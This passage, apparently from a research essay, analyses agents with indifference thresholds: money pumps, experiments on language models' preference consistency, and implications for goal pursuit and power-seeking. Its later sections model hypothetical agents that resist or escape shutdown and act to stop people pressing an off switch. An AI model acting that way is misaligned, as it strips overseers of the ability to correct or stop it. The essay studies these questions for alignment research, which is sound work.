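- **It can detect the problem.** A threshold agent doesn't notice a loss of 0.6, but it can notice a loss of 1.2 after two swaps.
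- **The likely losses are large enough to deserve attention.** This depends on how often the agent meets long series of bad offers.
- **The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.** Grace doubts that this always holds.
- **It can alter its own preferences.** A program may be able to edit a tolerance in its code, but an agent with poor senses needs better ones.

Grace is doubtful because an agent with circular preferences could instead conclude from its losses that losing the money was good, since each exchange was an improvement by its own standards. The problem can spread to other goods. If an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, it can swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. By repeating this, it can lose any amount of money without making a trade it objects to, so it is hard to say which outcomes it values.

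This doubt has less force for a threshold agent. The agent strictly prefers the item worth 10 to the one worth 8.8, but it doesn't strictly prefer to make either of the swaps that led from one to the other. Its preferences therefore give it a reason to avoid such losses and no reason to accept them. It can avoid them without narrowing its threshold.

An example from AI Impacts illustrates both ways of avoiding losses. A creature is indifferent about buying red balls at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls, so a trader could repeatedly sell it a red ball for 15 and buy it back for 10. The creature could stop this by fixing a price of 12. Grace expects that if it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on about that price, and is unlikely to acquire an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. The creature could also keep its range but buy only below 10 and sell only above 15. It would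 then never lose by trading, though it would miss any bargains in between.

### Which thresholds would pressure remove?

Bales accepts that human effort, competition between systems and AI-assisted research will make AI more competent, but doubts that this will make it immune to money pumps. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it, and has suitable goods to offer. People who can't use a money pump can still exploit an agent through lies, threats or superior knowledge, which also work against perfect maximizers. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive in fiercely competitive markets.

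Immunity also takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, such as understanding the stock market. Exact maximization over a detailed model of the world is also computationally intractable. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because more detailed preferences are harder to keep consistent.

An AI that designs its own successor faces another obstacle to removing cyclic preferences. If the AI has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, a successor without the cycle might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. The original AI would regard this as paying for something worse. A threshold agent doesn't have this problem, because a successor with the same utility function and a smaller threshold keeps all of the agent's strict preferences and adds some new ones, so it would never violate the agent's strict preferences when choosing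 between two options. The main obstacle to narrowing a threshold is therefore the resources that greater precision requires.

Bales concludes that AI will be pushed towards approximating an agent immune to exploitation, especially in situations that it is likely to meet or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. A formula in Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows why the approximation can stay rough where little is at stake. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with success probabilities u_L and u_R, and picks the worse one with probability w. Its regret, meaning the share of the best possible success rate that it gives up, is

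regret = w × |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R).

If two options have success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50, an agent with regret of at most 1% can choose the worse one no more than 2.25% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.89, it can choose by tossing a coin and its regret is still only about 0.6%. Training for low regret therefore forces an agent to notice large differences but not small ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to improve on a training objective, as the most prominent selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent has little to correct when a mistake barely affects the objective.

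Agents need more accurate probability estimates to do well on longer tasks. In part of Nayebi's analysis, the agent bets on whether an action will have a certain result more than k times in n attempts. A small difference in probability that hardly matters in one attempt can decide the bet when n is large. For agents that do well on these bets, the bound on the average error in their estimates shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but only down to a floor that depends on how much regret the training allows.

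Selection can also move precision to where it is most useful. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) describes an agent that sorts values into intervals and tosses a coin between two options in the same interval. Whenever a value lands in an interval, the boundaries on either side move slightly closer together. In the long run, every interval becomes equally likely to contain the next value, which minimizes the chance of a mistake. With three boundaries, two random options fall in the same interval a quarter of the time, so the agent makes a mistake in one choice out of eight. Nine boundaries reduce this to one in twenty.

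Indifference is transitive in this model because the boundaries are the same for every comparison. But Robson and colleagues also discuss a model by Luis Rayo and Gary Becker in which agents treat all choices within a certain band of utility as equivalent, much as threshold agents do. The best utility function in that model is a step, which puts all the agent's incentives at the point that matters most. In both models, evolution compensates for limited precision by changing how an agent values outcomes.

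Evolution doesn't always favour expected-utility maximization. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), reviewing earlier research, notes that natural selection may not favour preferences that maximize expected fitness when information is limited or everyone faces the same risk. Suppose each animal has either 2 offspring or an average of 0.4, with equal chances. If the risks are independent, the population grows by about 20% per generation. If all the animals share the same luck, one good and one bad generation multiply the population by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it shrinks. Each animal faces the same lottery in both cases, but selection favours accepting it only when the risks are independent. Robson and Robalino find that selection leads to expected utility when risks are independent, but may not when they are correlated.

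### Contracts that complete preferences

Another argument for pressure comes from *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. Two people are ordering a pizza together, and each can veto any change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first ranks anchovy below both and the second ranks it above both. The first would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and the second would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have the same pattern of preferences as a threshold agent, with pepperoni as High, anchovy as Middle and mushroom as Low.

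The two can do better by signing a contract in advance to give up one veto each. Suppose an agent has an equal chance of holding Low when someone offers Middle, and of holding Middle when someone offers High. If it refuses all swaps that it doesn't strictly prefer, it ends with Low or Middle. If it commits to accepting both, it ends with Middle or High. The chance of Middle is still one half, but the other half is now High instead of Low. If the agent is twice as likely to start with Middle, it can keep the chance of Middle unchanged by accepting High only half the time. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable, because an agent always has an incentive to complete them.

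That incentive may itself be too small for a threshold agent to notice. In the example, the contract raises the expected value from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6, so an agent with a threshold of 1 has no strict preference for signing. If it expects two such situations, the total gain is 1.2, so it prefers to sign.

Thornley replied that an agent with foresight doesn't need a contract. If it holds Low and knows it can swap to Middle and then to High, it will make both swaps. An agent without foresight doesn't know what it is missing, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change. Only a far-sighted outsider would have a reason to complete its preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or gradient descent might do this. Thornley objected that coherence arguments were supposed to show that advanced agents would change themselves. Designers may also want to keep preferential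 gaps, which Thornley hopes to use to build AI that doesn't resist being shut down.

Wentworth answered that even a far-sighted agent often doesn't know which offers will come. Thornley responded that the agent can give each possible offer a probability and compare the resulting gambles. This method works less well for a threshold agent. If a swap from Low to Middle leads to an offer of High with probability p, the swap is worth 0.6 + 0.6p. The agent strictly prefers it only if p is greater than 2/3, so it may miss High even with foresight.

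The case for completing preferences is also stronger for threshold agents than for agents with preferential gaps. The preferences of the person choosing between music and law don't settle which job comes first, so whoever completes them has to decide. A threshold agent's trace already ranks High above Middle and Middle above Low, so a designer only has to make the agent follow it. If the agent stores its estimates and has enough options for comparison, this means taking the option with the higher estimate, without drawing more samples. The agent would then have complete preferences, though it would still make mistakes when its estimates were wrong.

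### Would thresholds shrink relative to the stakes?

More capable agents will probably give up less value for each sample they compute. If they give up a thousandth as much, the formula makes the best threshold a tenth as large. Higher stakes also favour relatively smaller thresholds. If all option values and their noise become 1,000 times larger while the value given up per sample stays the same, the best threshold becomes only 100 times larger, so it shrinks to a tenth of its size relative to the stakes. Falling thresholds would fit *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which found stronger preferences and fewer cycles in more capable models.

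The ratio of the threshold to the stakes can also rise if more capable agents take on harder problems. Suppose an agent moves from buying supplies to planning a company's next decade, and the stakes become ten times larger and the noise a hundred times larger. The best threshold is then about 22 times larger, so the ratio more than doubles. Each sample may also take longer, because the agent has to simulate a decade rather than a delivery. Reducing noise also doesn't remove every departure from the ideal. Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024) find in *Risk Perception* that an agent which combines its signals too coarsely can keep distorted attitudes to risk even as the noise in those signals vanishes.

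An agent that loses value through a series of bad swaps gains little by reducing its threshold. Cutting the threshold δ from 1 to 0.01 takes 10,000 times as many samples and only slows the losses, whereas using its original holding as a benchmark limits them with almost no extra effort. Pressure to avoid losses is therefore more likely to change how an agent handles ties than to remove its threshold.

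## What do tests of current AI systems show?

No published experiment appears to test directly whether an AI system's preferences form a semiorder. Language models often choose inconsistently between options of similar value, as an agent with an indifference threshold would. But random noise, a habit of picking the first option listed, or several competing rankings can produce the same choices, and most tests cannot distinguish these explanations.

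### Telling thresholds from noise

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because it usually draws its words at random from a set of probabilities. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of variable choices in 1927. Each option has an average utility μ, but its utility on any one occasion varies around that average, and the agent takes whichever option is ahead at the time. If the difference between two options varies with a standard deviation of s, then

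P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The chance of choosing A rises smoothly from 50%, when the averages are equal, towards 100%.

To turn these chances into preferences we need a cutoff. Suppose we say that the agent prefers A to B only if it chooses A more than 75% of the time. Φ reaches 75% at 0.67, so

A ≻ B exactly when μ(A) > μ(B) + 0.67s.

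This is a semiorder with a threshold of 0.67s. If s is 1.48, the threshold is 1, and our three options give the following results.

| Comparison | Difference | How often the agent chooses the better option | Preference at a 50% cutoff? | Preference at a 75% cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and Low | 1.2 | 79% | yes | yes |
| High and Middle | 0.6 | 66% | yes | no |
| Middle and Low | 0.6 | 66% | yes | no |

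The same choices form a complete ranking at one cutoff and a semiorder at the other. At a cutoff of 90%, they contain no preferences. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) avoids picking a cutoff by checking an agent's choices for rationality at every one. It builds on an idea Fishburn published in 1978.

An agent may also have a sharp threshold. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) simulates choosers who compare options on one attribute at a time, ignore differences of up to 0.2, and choose at random if no attribute differs by more. Such a chooser's chance of picking the better option jumps from 50% to 100% at the threshold. To distinguish a sharp threshold from Thurstone's smooth curve, an experimenter has to vary the difference in small steps.

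The 75% rule guarantees a semiorder only if every comparison is equally noisy. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a large study of language models' preferences, uses a version of Thurstone's model in which each option has its own amount of noise. Suppose an agent values A at exactly 0.1 and A′ at exactly 0, while its values for B and B′ average 0.6 and −0.4, each with a standard deviation of 1. It always chooses A over A′. It also prefers B to B′, because their averages differ by 1.0, which exceeds that pair's threshold of 0.95. When either A or A′ is compared with either B or B′, the threshold is 0.67 and the difference is at most 0.6, so the agent has no preference. This is the "two plus two" pattern, which no threshold agent can have and which the Precaution Money Pump exploits.

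Another limitation of Thurstone's model with equal noise is that the chance of choosing an option depends only on the difference in utility. Ryan (2015) notes in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* that models of this kind fail when one option is obviously better but only by a small amount. They predict near-random choice, although people rarely choose the worse option in such cases.

### Why an absence of cycles proves little

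Many experiments make a model answer "A" or "B", take the majority answer for each pair, and count cycles. This procedure cannot detect intransitive indifference because it doesn't let the model express indifference. In the table above, the majority answers put High over Middle and Middle over Low, so the agent looks like an ordinary maximizer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forced choice can also make a fully rational agent look boundedly rational when it cannot compare the options.

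Even an agent that tosses a coin at every tie produces few cycles. Suppose the values of its options are spread evenly over some range, and it treats two options as tied when their values differ by less than a threshold of 8% of that range. About 15% of all pairs are then tied. Three options can form a cycle only if the middle one is within the threshold of both the others, which is true of about 3.5% of triples. The coin tosses produce a cycle in a quarter of those triples, so fewer than 1% of all triples form one.

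Letting a model answer that it has no preference may not help. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of preferences and asked them to compare bundles that the list did not rank. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", even when the list was in ordinary language, though they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. This experiment tests reasoning about given preferences, not the models' own, but it suggests that a model without a preference will name an option anyway.

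### Budgets, bets and money-pump indices

Some tests don't use pairwise choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing AI systems with theorems that state exactly which choices a utility function could explain. The paper sets out these tests and reviews other people's experiments, but reports no new ones.

One test uses a theorem about spending by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a shopper spends $12 on 2 apples and 5 oranges. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $12 on 5 apples and 2 oranges. Each week, the other basket would have cost only $9. The shopper seems to prefer each basket to the other, so no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both choices. Afriat proved that such a utility function exists for a set of choices if and only if the choices contain no contradiction of this kind,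 whether it involves two choices or a longer cycle.

Two indices measure how serious a contradiction is:

- **The cost-efficiency index** is the largest share of the budget at which the contradiction disappears, if we count only baskets that cost no more than that share as rejected alternatives. For the shopper, it is 9/12 = 0.75. Consistent choices score 1.
- **A money-pump index** measures how much a trader could extract. A trader who bought each basket when it cost $9 and sold it to the shopper for $12 would make $6 on sales of $24, or 25%.

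Afriat's test can detect a threshold agent whose choices among High, Middle and Low form a cycle, because it treats the chosen basket as at least as good as every affordable one and requires these comparisons to be transitive. But a small threshold barely changes the cost-efficiency index. Suppose the best affordable basket has value V, proportional to the budget. An agent that always chooses a basket within δ of the best then scores at least 1 − δ/V. This is because any basket costing at most that fraction of the budget is worth at most V − δ, and the agent's chosen basket is worth at least that much.

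Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, divided budgets in four settings: risk, time, food, and sharing with others. Its average score exceeded 0.997 in each, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. An agent whose threshold was 0.3% of the value of its budget would also score at least 0.997, so the result limits how large a threshold GPT-3.5 could have but doesn't rule one out. Andrews adds that the tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets, so harder tests might find more violations.

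Another test uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem about probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, a trader can sell it a $1 ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.10, though only one ticket will pay. The test measures the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked, which is 5 cents here. It assumes that the model will buy at the prices it names, even though the model expects no gain from doing so. A model that accepted only bets it strictly preferred would buy neither ticket. According to Andrews, researchers have found substantial inconsistencies in probabilities even among models that reason at length, and Chadwick and colleagues have shown how to build Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) and money pumps against language models.

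### Measuring thresholds in forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer in pairs drawn from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples contained a cycle. The coin-tossing agent with a threshold of 8% would also have cycles in fewer than 1% of triples.

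Their measure of completeness, how often a model gave the same answer to the same comparison, is more informative. Larger models were more consistent. In Thurstone's model, consistency rises when the noise shrinks relative to the differences in utility, and a 75% threshold shrinks with the noise. The result is therefore evidence that thresholds fall with scale, but the researchers did not check whether the remaining unranked pairs fit a semiorder.

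In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different average returns and risks. For seven models they read the internal scores behind each answer, and for the others they mostly relied on repeated choices. They then estimated κ, the amount by which one extra percentage point of return raises an option's score. With the standard randomness setting, a model chooses an option 75% of the time when that option's score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than the other's, so the 75% threshold is 1.10/κ percentage points of return.

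Google's Gemma 4 31B has a κ of 1.482 and a threshold of 0.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has a κ of 0.039 and a threshold of 28 points. The returns on offer ranged only from 2% to 18%, so no difference in return alone would make Llama choose the better portfolio 75% of the time. Yet it scored 0.994 out of 1 for transitivity, because that test uses only which option has the higher score, not by how much.

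These thresholds depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its answer. Halving the temperature halves them, and at zero the model always gives the answer with the higher score. But another threshold can remain. Suppose a model adds a bonus b to the score of whichever option comes first. At zero temperature, it chooses X in both orders exactly when

u(X) > u(Y) + b.

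When Buchanan and Foster offered Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku two identical portfolios, about 96% of its choices went to the same position on average. If that position adds a constant bonus b to a portfolio's value, b is worth roughly 8 percentage points of return. If we then count a choice as a preference only when the model picks the same portfolio in both orders, these preferences form a semiorder with b as the threshold. Buchanan and Foster average over the two orders to remove the position bias, which is sensible for estimating attitudes to risk but hides the threshold.

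### Do small improvements change the choice?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the closest thing to a sweetening test in *Incoherent Values?*, which criticizes the claim that language models have coherent values. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 choose between each version and 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should never choose a statement less often as it improves. On average, this held for 59.5% of the seven-version series, with a range from 10% to 80%.

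Ajayi and colleagues count a model's preferences as intransitive when it prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but prefers B to the improved A. For a threshold agent, both comparisons with B may be ties, so this pattern need not be a cycle of strict preferences. An agent that broke each tie by tossing a coin would fail this test almost every time, while an agent that always broke ties the same way would pass. The test therefore measures how an agent breaks ties as well as what it prefers.

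The paper acknowledges that some neighbouring versions may be indistinguishable to the models, but its other results make this unlikely as a general explanation. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. Even if every mistake involved neighbouring versions, they would still have got about 90% of the neighbouring comparisons right. So the models can distinguish the versions, but an improvement does not reliably change their choice when the other option is something different. This resembles the buying program that counts every cent between two quotes from one supplier but compares different suppliers coarsely. If the resemblance is real, these models could have the two-plus-two pattern.

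In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the average win rate hardly changed from the worst version to the best. A wide gap between unlike goods would cause this, but a simpler explanation is that the comparison statements were much better or much worse than every version. Most reported win rates were close to 0 or 1, which favours the simpler explanation. Finding a gap would require sweetening options that the model chooses about equally often.

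### One ranking or several?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used two cutoffs on the same data. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of physical harm. The violations covered seven moral principles, giving 21 pairs. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total. They directly read each model's probability of answering "1" or "2".

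| Model | Sets that fit one ranking at 50% | Sets that fit one ranking at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

DeepSeek's results are what we would expect from a threshold agent, whose majority choices follow a ranking even though many pairs are too close to produce a strong choice. But a set also fails at 90% if its strong choices conflict, and Wasson and colleagues do not report whether the strong choices form a semiorder. Anyone with the data could check this by looking for the two patterns that a semiorder forbids in each set's 21 probabilities.

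Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets made four of the five models appear to have a consistent ranking, but for three of those four, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) also found that minor changes in presentation could produce very different output.

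In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that noise around a single ranking cannot explain such inconsistencies. They gave seven openly available models all the pairs from four sets of 50 items: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. They tested a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly every model broke the rule by more than chance would allow, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

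A constant threshold cannot explain this. Chawla and colleagues rank the items by how often each wins, then check triples in that order. If the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on their difference in value, a larger difference never lowers it. But unequal thresholds can explain it. The buyer in our housing example always chooses the best surveyed house over the middle one, but may toss a coin between either of them and the house in the photographs. Under the rule, the buyer should always choose the best house over the photographed one, but does so only half the time. The test assumes that all items are equally noisy, so it does not rule out an interval order.

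They propose instead that a model has several rankings and draws one at random for each choice. On the moral dilemmas, their method found the equivalent of about five rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one in Gemma 4 31B. Several rankings predicted unseen choices better than one did, mainly for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. If a model draws on two rankings equally often, it chooses an option more than 75% of the time only when both rankings favour it. If only choices above that cutoff count as preferences, the model behaves like an agent with a set of utility functions, and it can have the two-plus-two pattern. Several rankings can also reflect confusion about facts. For example, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

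### Do more capable models have smaller thresholds?

The portfolio experiment allows a comparison within families of models. The thresholds below follow from the estimates of κ.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 28 points (8B) | 6.8 points (70B) |
| Qwen 3 | 3.5 points (8B) | 1.7 points (14B) |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 points (mini) | 2.9 points (standard) |
| Claude | 2.8 points (4.5 Haiku) | 3.9 points (4.6 Sonnet) |

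The larger model has the smaller threshold in the first two families and the larger one in the other two, although the difference for GPT-4o is within the margin of error. Ajayi and colleagues also find no steady improvement with size. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed their test in 25% of cases, the middle one in 54% and the largest in 41%.

Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help more. It raised GPT-5.4's three scores to 58%, 74% and 59%, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 80% to 71%. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in *Sparks of Rationality* and found that models complied more often when they reasoned first.

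Tak and colleagues also offered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. Its choices switched sharply where the two had equal expected value, so its threshold for these gambles was close to zero. But the model could calculate each expected value from the numbers in the question, so we should not expect the same precision when it compares options without such numbers, such as a job and a friendship.

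### An experiment that would test for semiorders

A direct test could begin with about 30 dissimilar options that can each include some money, such as grants to different charities. The model would choose between every pair 400 times, half in each order, at a normal temperature. This takes 174,000 choices, fewer than half as many as Ajayi and colleagues collected for each model. With 400 trials per pair, the standard error of a choice rate near 75% is about 2 percentage points, compared with 10 points for 20 trials, so the test could usually distinguish 66% from 79%. The experimenter should analyse the two orders separately, because a model that always picks the first option and a model that chooses at random would both average 50% across them.

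The first step is to look for triples like High, Middle and Low, in which only the widest difference passes the cutoff. The next is to count the patterns that a semiorder forbids and compare the totals with what sampling error would produce if the true preferences formed a semiorder. Repeating both steps at several cutoffs would show whether the results depend on using 75%.

Adding sweeteners would then distinguish a general threshold from coarse comparison of unlike goods. The experimenter would take two grants that the model chooses about equally often, add $1, $10 or $100 to one, and compare the improved grant with both the original and the rival. Sweetening the rival too would show whether the four grants form a two-plus-two pattern, in which the model prefers each improved grant to its original but has no preference between versions of different grants.

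An experimenter could find the source of a model's imprecision by diluting gambles. Suppose the model chooses High over Low 79% of the time, and the experimenter then mixes each half and half with Middle. The figure falls to 66% if the noise affects the comparison as a whole, but stays at 79% if the noise comes from uncertainty about what High and Low are worth, because mixing halves that noise along with the difference in value. The experimenter has to repeat each choice, because noise can look like a violation of independence. Ryan describes an experiment in which 24 people faced the same 28 choices on three consecutive days, and most of the violations came from people whose answers had changed between days.

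Finally, the experimenter could give the model a grant and repeatedly offer to swap it for a slightly worse one. Some runs would keep all the offers in one conversation, and others would start a new conversation for each offer. If the model stops after a noticeable total loss in the single conversation but continues when the conversations are separate, it is using its memory to limit its losses. If it continues in both, it is open to the unlimited losses of the permissive rule.

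## What can be predicted about goal-directed behaviour?

We cannot tell from coherence alone whether an agent has goals. If an agent does care about outcomes, an indifference threshold leaves its large incentives almost unchanged, so it will still resist a shutdown that would lead to outcomes it considers much worse. Its behaviour is harder to predict when differences are small or harms are rare, because it then depends on how the agent breaks ties.

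### Three claims about advanced AI

Discussions of coherence arguments often run together three claims:

- **Representation.** The agent acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function.
- **Goal pursuit.** The agent consistently brings about certain outcomes across many situations.
- **Power-seeking.** The agent acquires resources and resists shutdown, because this helps it to achieve its goals.

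The coherence argument concludes only that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Bales therefore treats it as a separate premise that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that representation does not imply goal pursuit, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be the history of everything the robot has observed and done so far, and let a be an action it could take next. Define

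U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact take a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 at every step and nothing could score higher, so it maximizes U. If its actions affect how long it lasts, we also have to set the score to 0 permanently after any departure from its actual behaviour. Otherwise a maximizer of U might stop twitching for a moment to avoid breaking and collect more points later. The same construction works for an agent that always takes the option labelled "A".

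A utility function over histories can also represent a threshold agent, even though no ordinary utility function over High, Middle and Low can. When the agent would take either High or Middle, we give both actions a score of 1, so either choice maximizes the function. Intransitive indifference therefore doesn't rule out representation in this very weak sense.

A utility function helps with prediction only if we limit what it can depend on. We can predict that a threshold agent will take High every time if we know its values for High and Low, but we can't predict any of an agent's choices if we know only that it perfectly maximizes some function of histories.

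### Replies to Shah

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. People on both sides have since suggested what that connection might be.

Training may be one basis for predicting goal-directed behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers give a program higher scores for better results. A robot that twitches or trades in circles gets low scores, so training removes this behaviour even though some utility function over histories would justify it. Shah agrees that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but this prediction comes from facts about developers and training, and the theorems add little to it. The prediction also applies to agents that ignore small differences.

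Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that agents with preferences tend to become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, because incoherence wastes effort. AI Impacts compares this waste to two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. An agent that becomes more coherent will probably keep roughly its old aims, so it is more likely to pursue them forcefully than to become a robot that only twitches. A threshold agent already avoids most of this waste when a lot is at stake, because its strict preferences never conflict. It can still work against itself when little is at stake, for example by choosing High over Middle one day and Middle over High the next.

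We can also predict more from a representation if we choose a resource in advance, such as money or energy, and ask whether the agent wastes it. Suppose a $1 bet on a coin toss returns $3 for a correct guess, so the agent gains $2 or loses $1. If it picks heads or tails at random, it gains $0.50 on average however the coin lands. An ordinary maximizer of expected money therefore never declines the bet. An agent with a threshold of $1 may decline, but it falls only $0.50 short of the best expected result if heads and tails are equally likely.

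Suppose an agent can randomize among its options and never settles for a choice when another would be better by more than δ in every possible state of the world. Then there are probabilities for those states under which its choice is within δ of the highest expected utility. The set of results the agent could achieve and the set of results more than δ better than its choice in every state are both convex and do not overlap, so a flat surface separates them, and the slope of that surface gives the probabilities. An agent that avoids large, certain waste of a resource therefore approximately maximizes that resource.

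Shah also pointed out that in a world without uncertainty, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and it would be strange if the dangers of AI followed from that. If the dangers don't follow from having a transitive ranking, an agent isn't safe merely because its indifference is intransitive.

### From goals to power-seeking

An agent with goals usually has a reason to stay in operation, but other goals may outweigh it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that even if survival helps with one goal, the agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. To predict whether an agent will resist shutdown, we need to know which goals it has and how much weight it gives them.

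Some researchers try to avoid this difficulty by considering all the values an agent could have. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown under most reward functions, which assign a score to each state of the world. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár applied a similar idea to situations that an agent did not meet in training. When a set of values favours shutting down in such a situation, we can swap the value of being off with the value of a state the agent can keep returning to. The new set favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. When there are many such states to swap, most sets of values favour staying on.

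To estimate how much a threshold changes this, suppose the values of staying on and shutting down are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum.

| Largest possible value | Ordinary maximizer prefers to stay on | Agent with a threshold of 1 prefers to stay on | Threshold agent has no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 50% | 49% | 2% |

The threshold makes a large difference when the values are small and almost none when they are large.

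A more serious objection is to the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any values that fit its training. Thorstad argues that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because it is new to them, and that leading AI systems generalize in a similar way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to Turner and colleagues, that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of what it will do with the values it has.

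### What an agent with a threshold of 1 will do

Suppose we do know what an agent values, and it cares about the outcomes below. It compares expected values with a threshold of 1.

| Opportunity | Expected gain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire a resource worth 0.4 | 0.4 | no preference |
| Acquire three such resources at once | 1.2 | acquires them |
| Escape a shutdown that would cost it 60 | 60 | escapes |
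| Reduce the chance of that shutdown by 1 percentage point | 0.6 | no preference |
| Reduce it by 2 percentage points | 1.2 | reduces it |
| Remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 500 | 0.5 | no preference |

The threshold agent makes decisions about serious resistance much as a maximizer does. If an escape attempt lowers utility by 5 and succeeds with probability p, its expected value is 60p − 5. An ordinary maximizer tries when p is above 8.3%, and the threshold agent always tries when p is above 10%.

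The threshold matters more when the agent has only a little influence over its shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can change the chance that someone presses its off switch. Under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses the switch will reliably act to prevent anyone from pressing it. The threshold agent violates the condition that it must care about any increase in the chance of a better result, so it may leave the switch alone when it could reduce the chance of a press by only one percentage point. But if it has fifty separate opportunities like this, its tie-breaking rule determines whether it takes none of them or all fifty.

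The same is true of rare harms. If the agent does nothing about the one-in-a-thousand risk and faces it independently 1,000 times, the chance that it loses 500 at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The chance is about 39% if the agent tosses a coin each time to decide whether to remove the risk, and zero if it always removes it. None of these rules violates a strict preference in any single decision. The agent would do much better by choosing one policy for the whole series. Three exposures together have an expected loss of about 1.5, so it would strictly prefer a free precaution that covered all three.

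Whether an agent neglects small risks also depends on the source of the threshold. Suppose an agent of the kind in Nakamura's theorem knows exactly what it has now, but can value a possible loss only at between 400 and 500. If the loss has a probability of 0.001, the expected loss is between 0.4 and 0.5. The range for the gamble is therefore 0.1 wide and lies entirely below the value of what the agent has. This agent notices the risk, whereas an agent that ignores all differences of less than 1 between whole gambles neglects it.

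### Gaps that do not depend on the stakes

The threshold agent is easy to shut down only when the stakes are low. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that allow shutdown even when the stakes are high. These agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent that makes paperclips would prefer making five to making four if it would be shut down on Tuesday either way. It would have no preference between making four before a shutdown on Tuesday and making a million before a shutdown on Friday. Here, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

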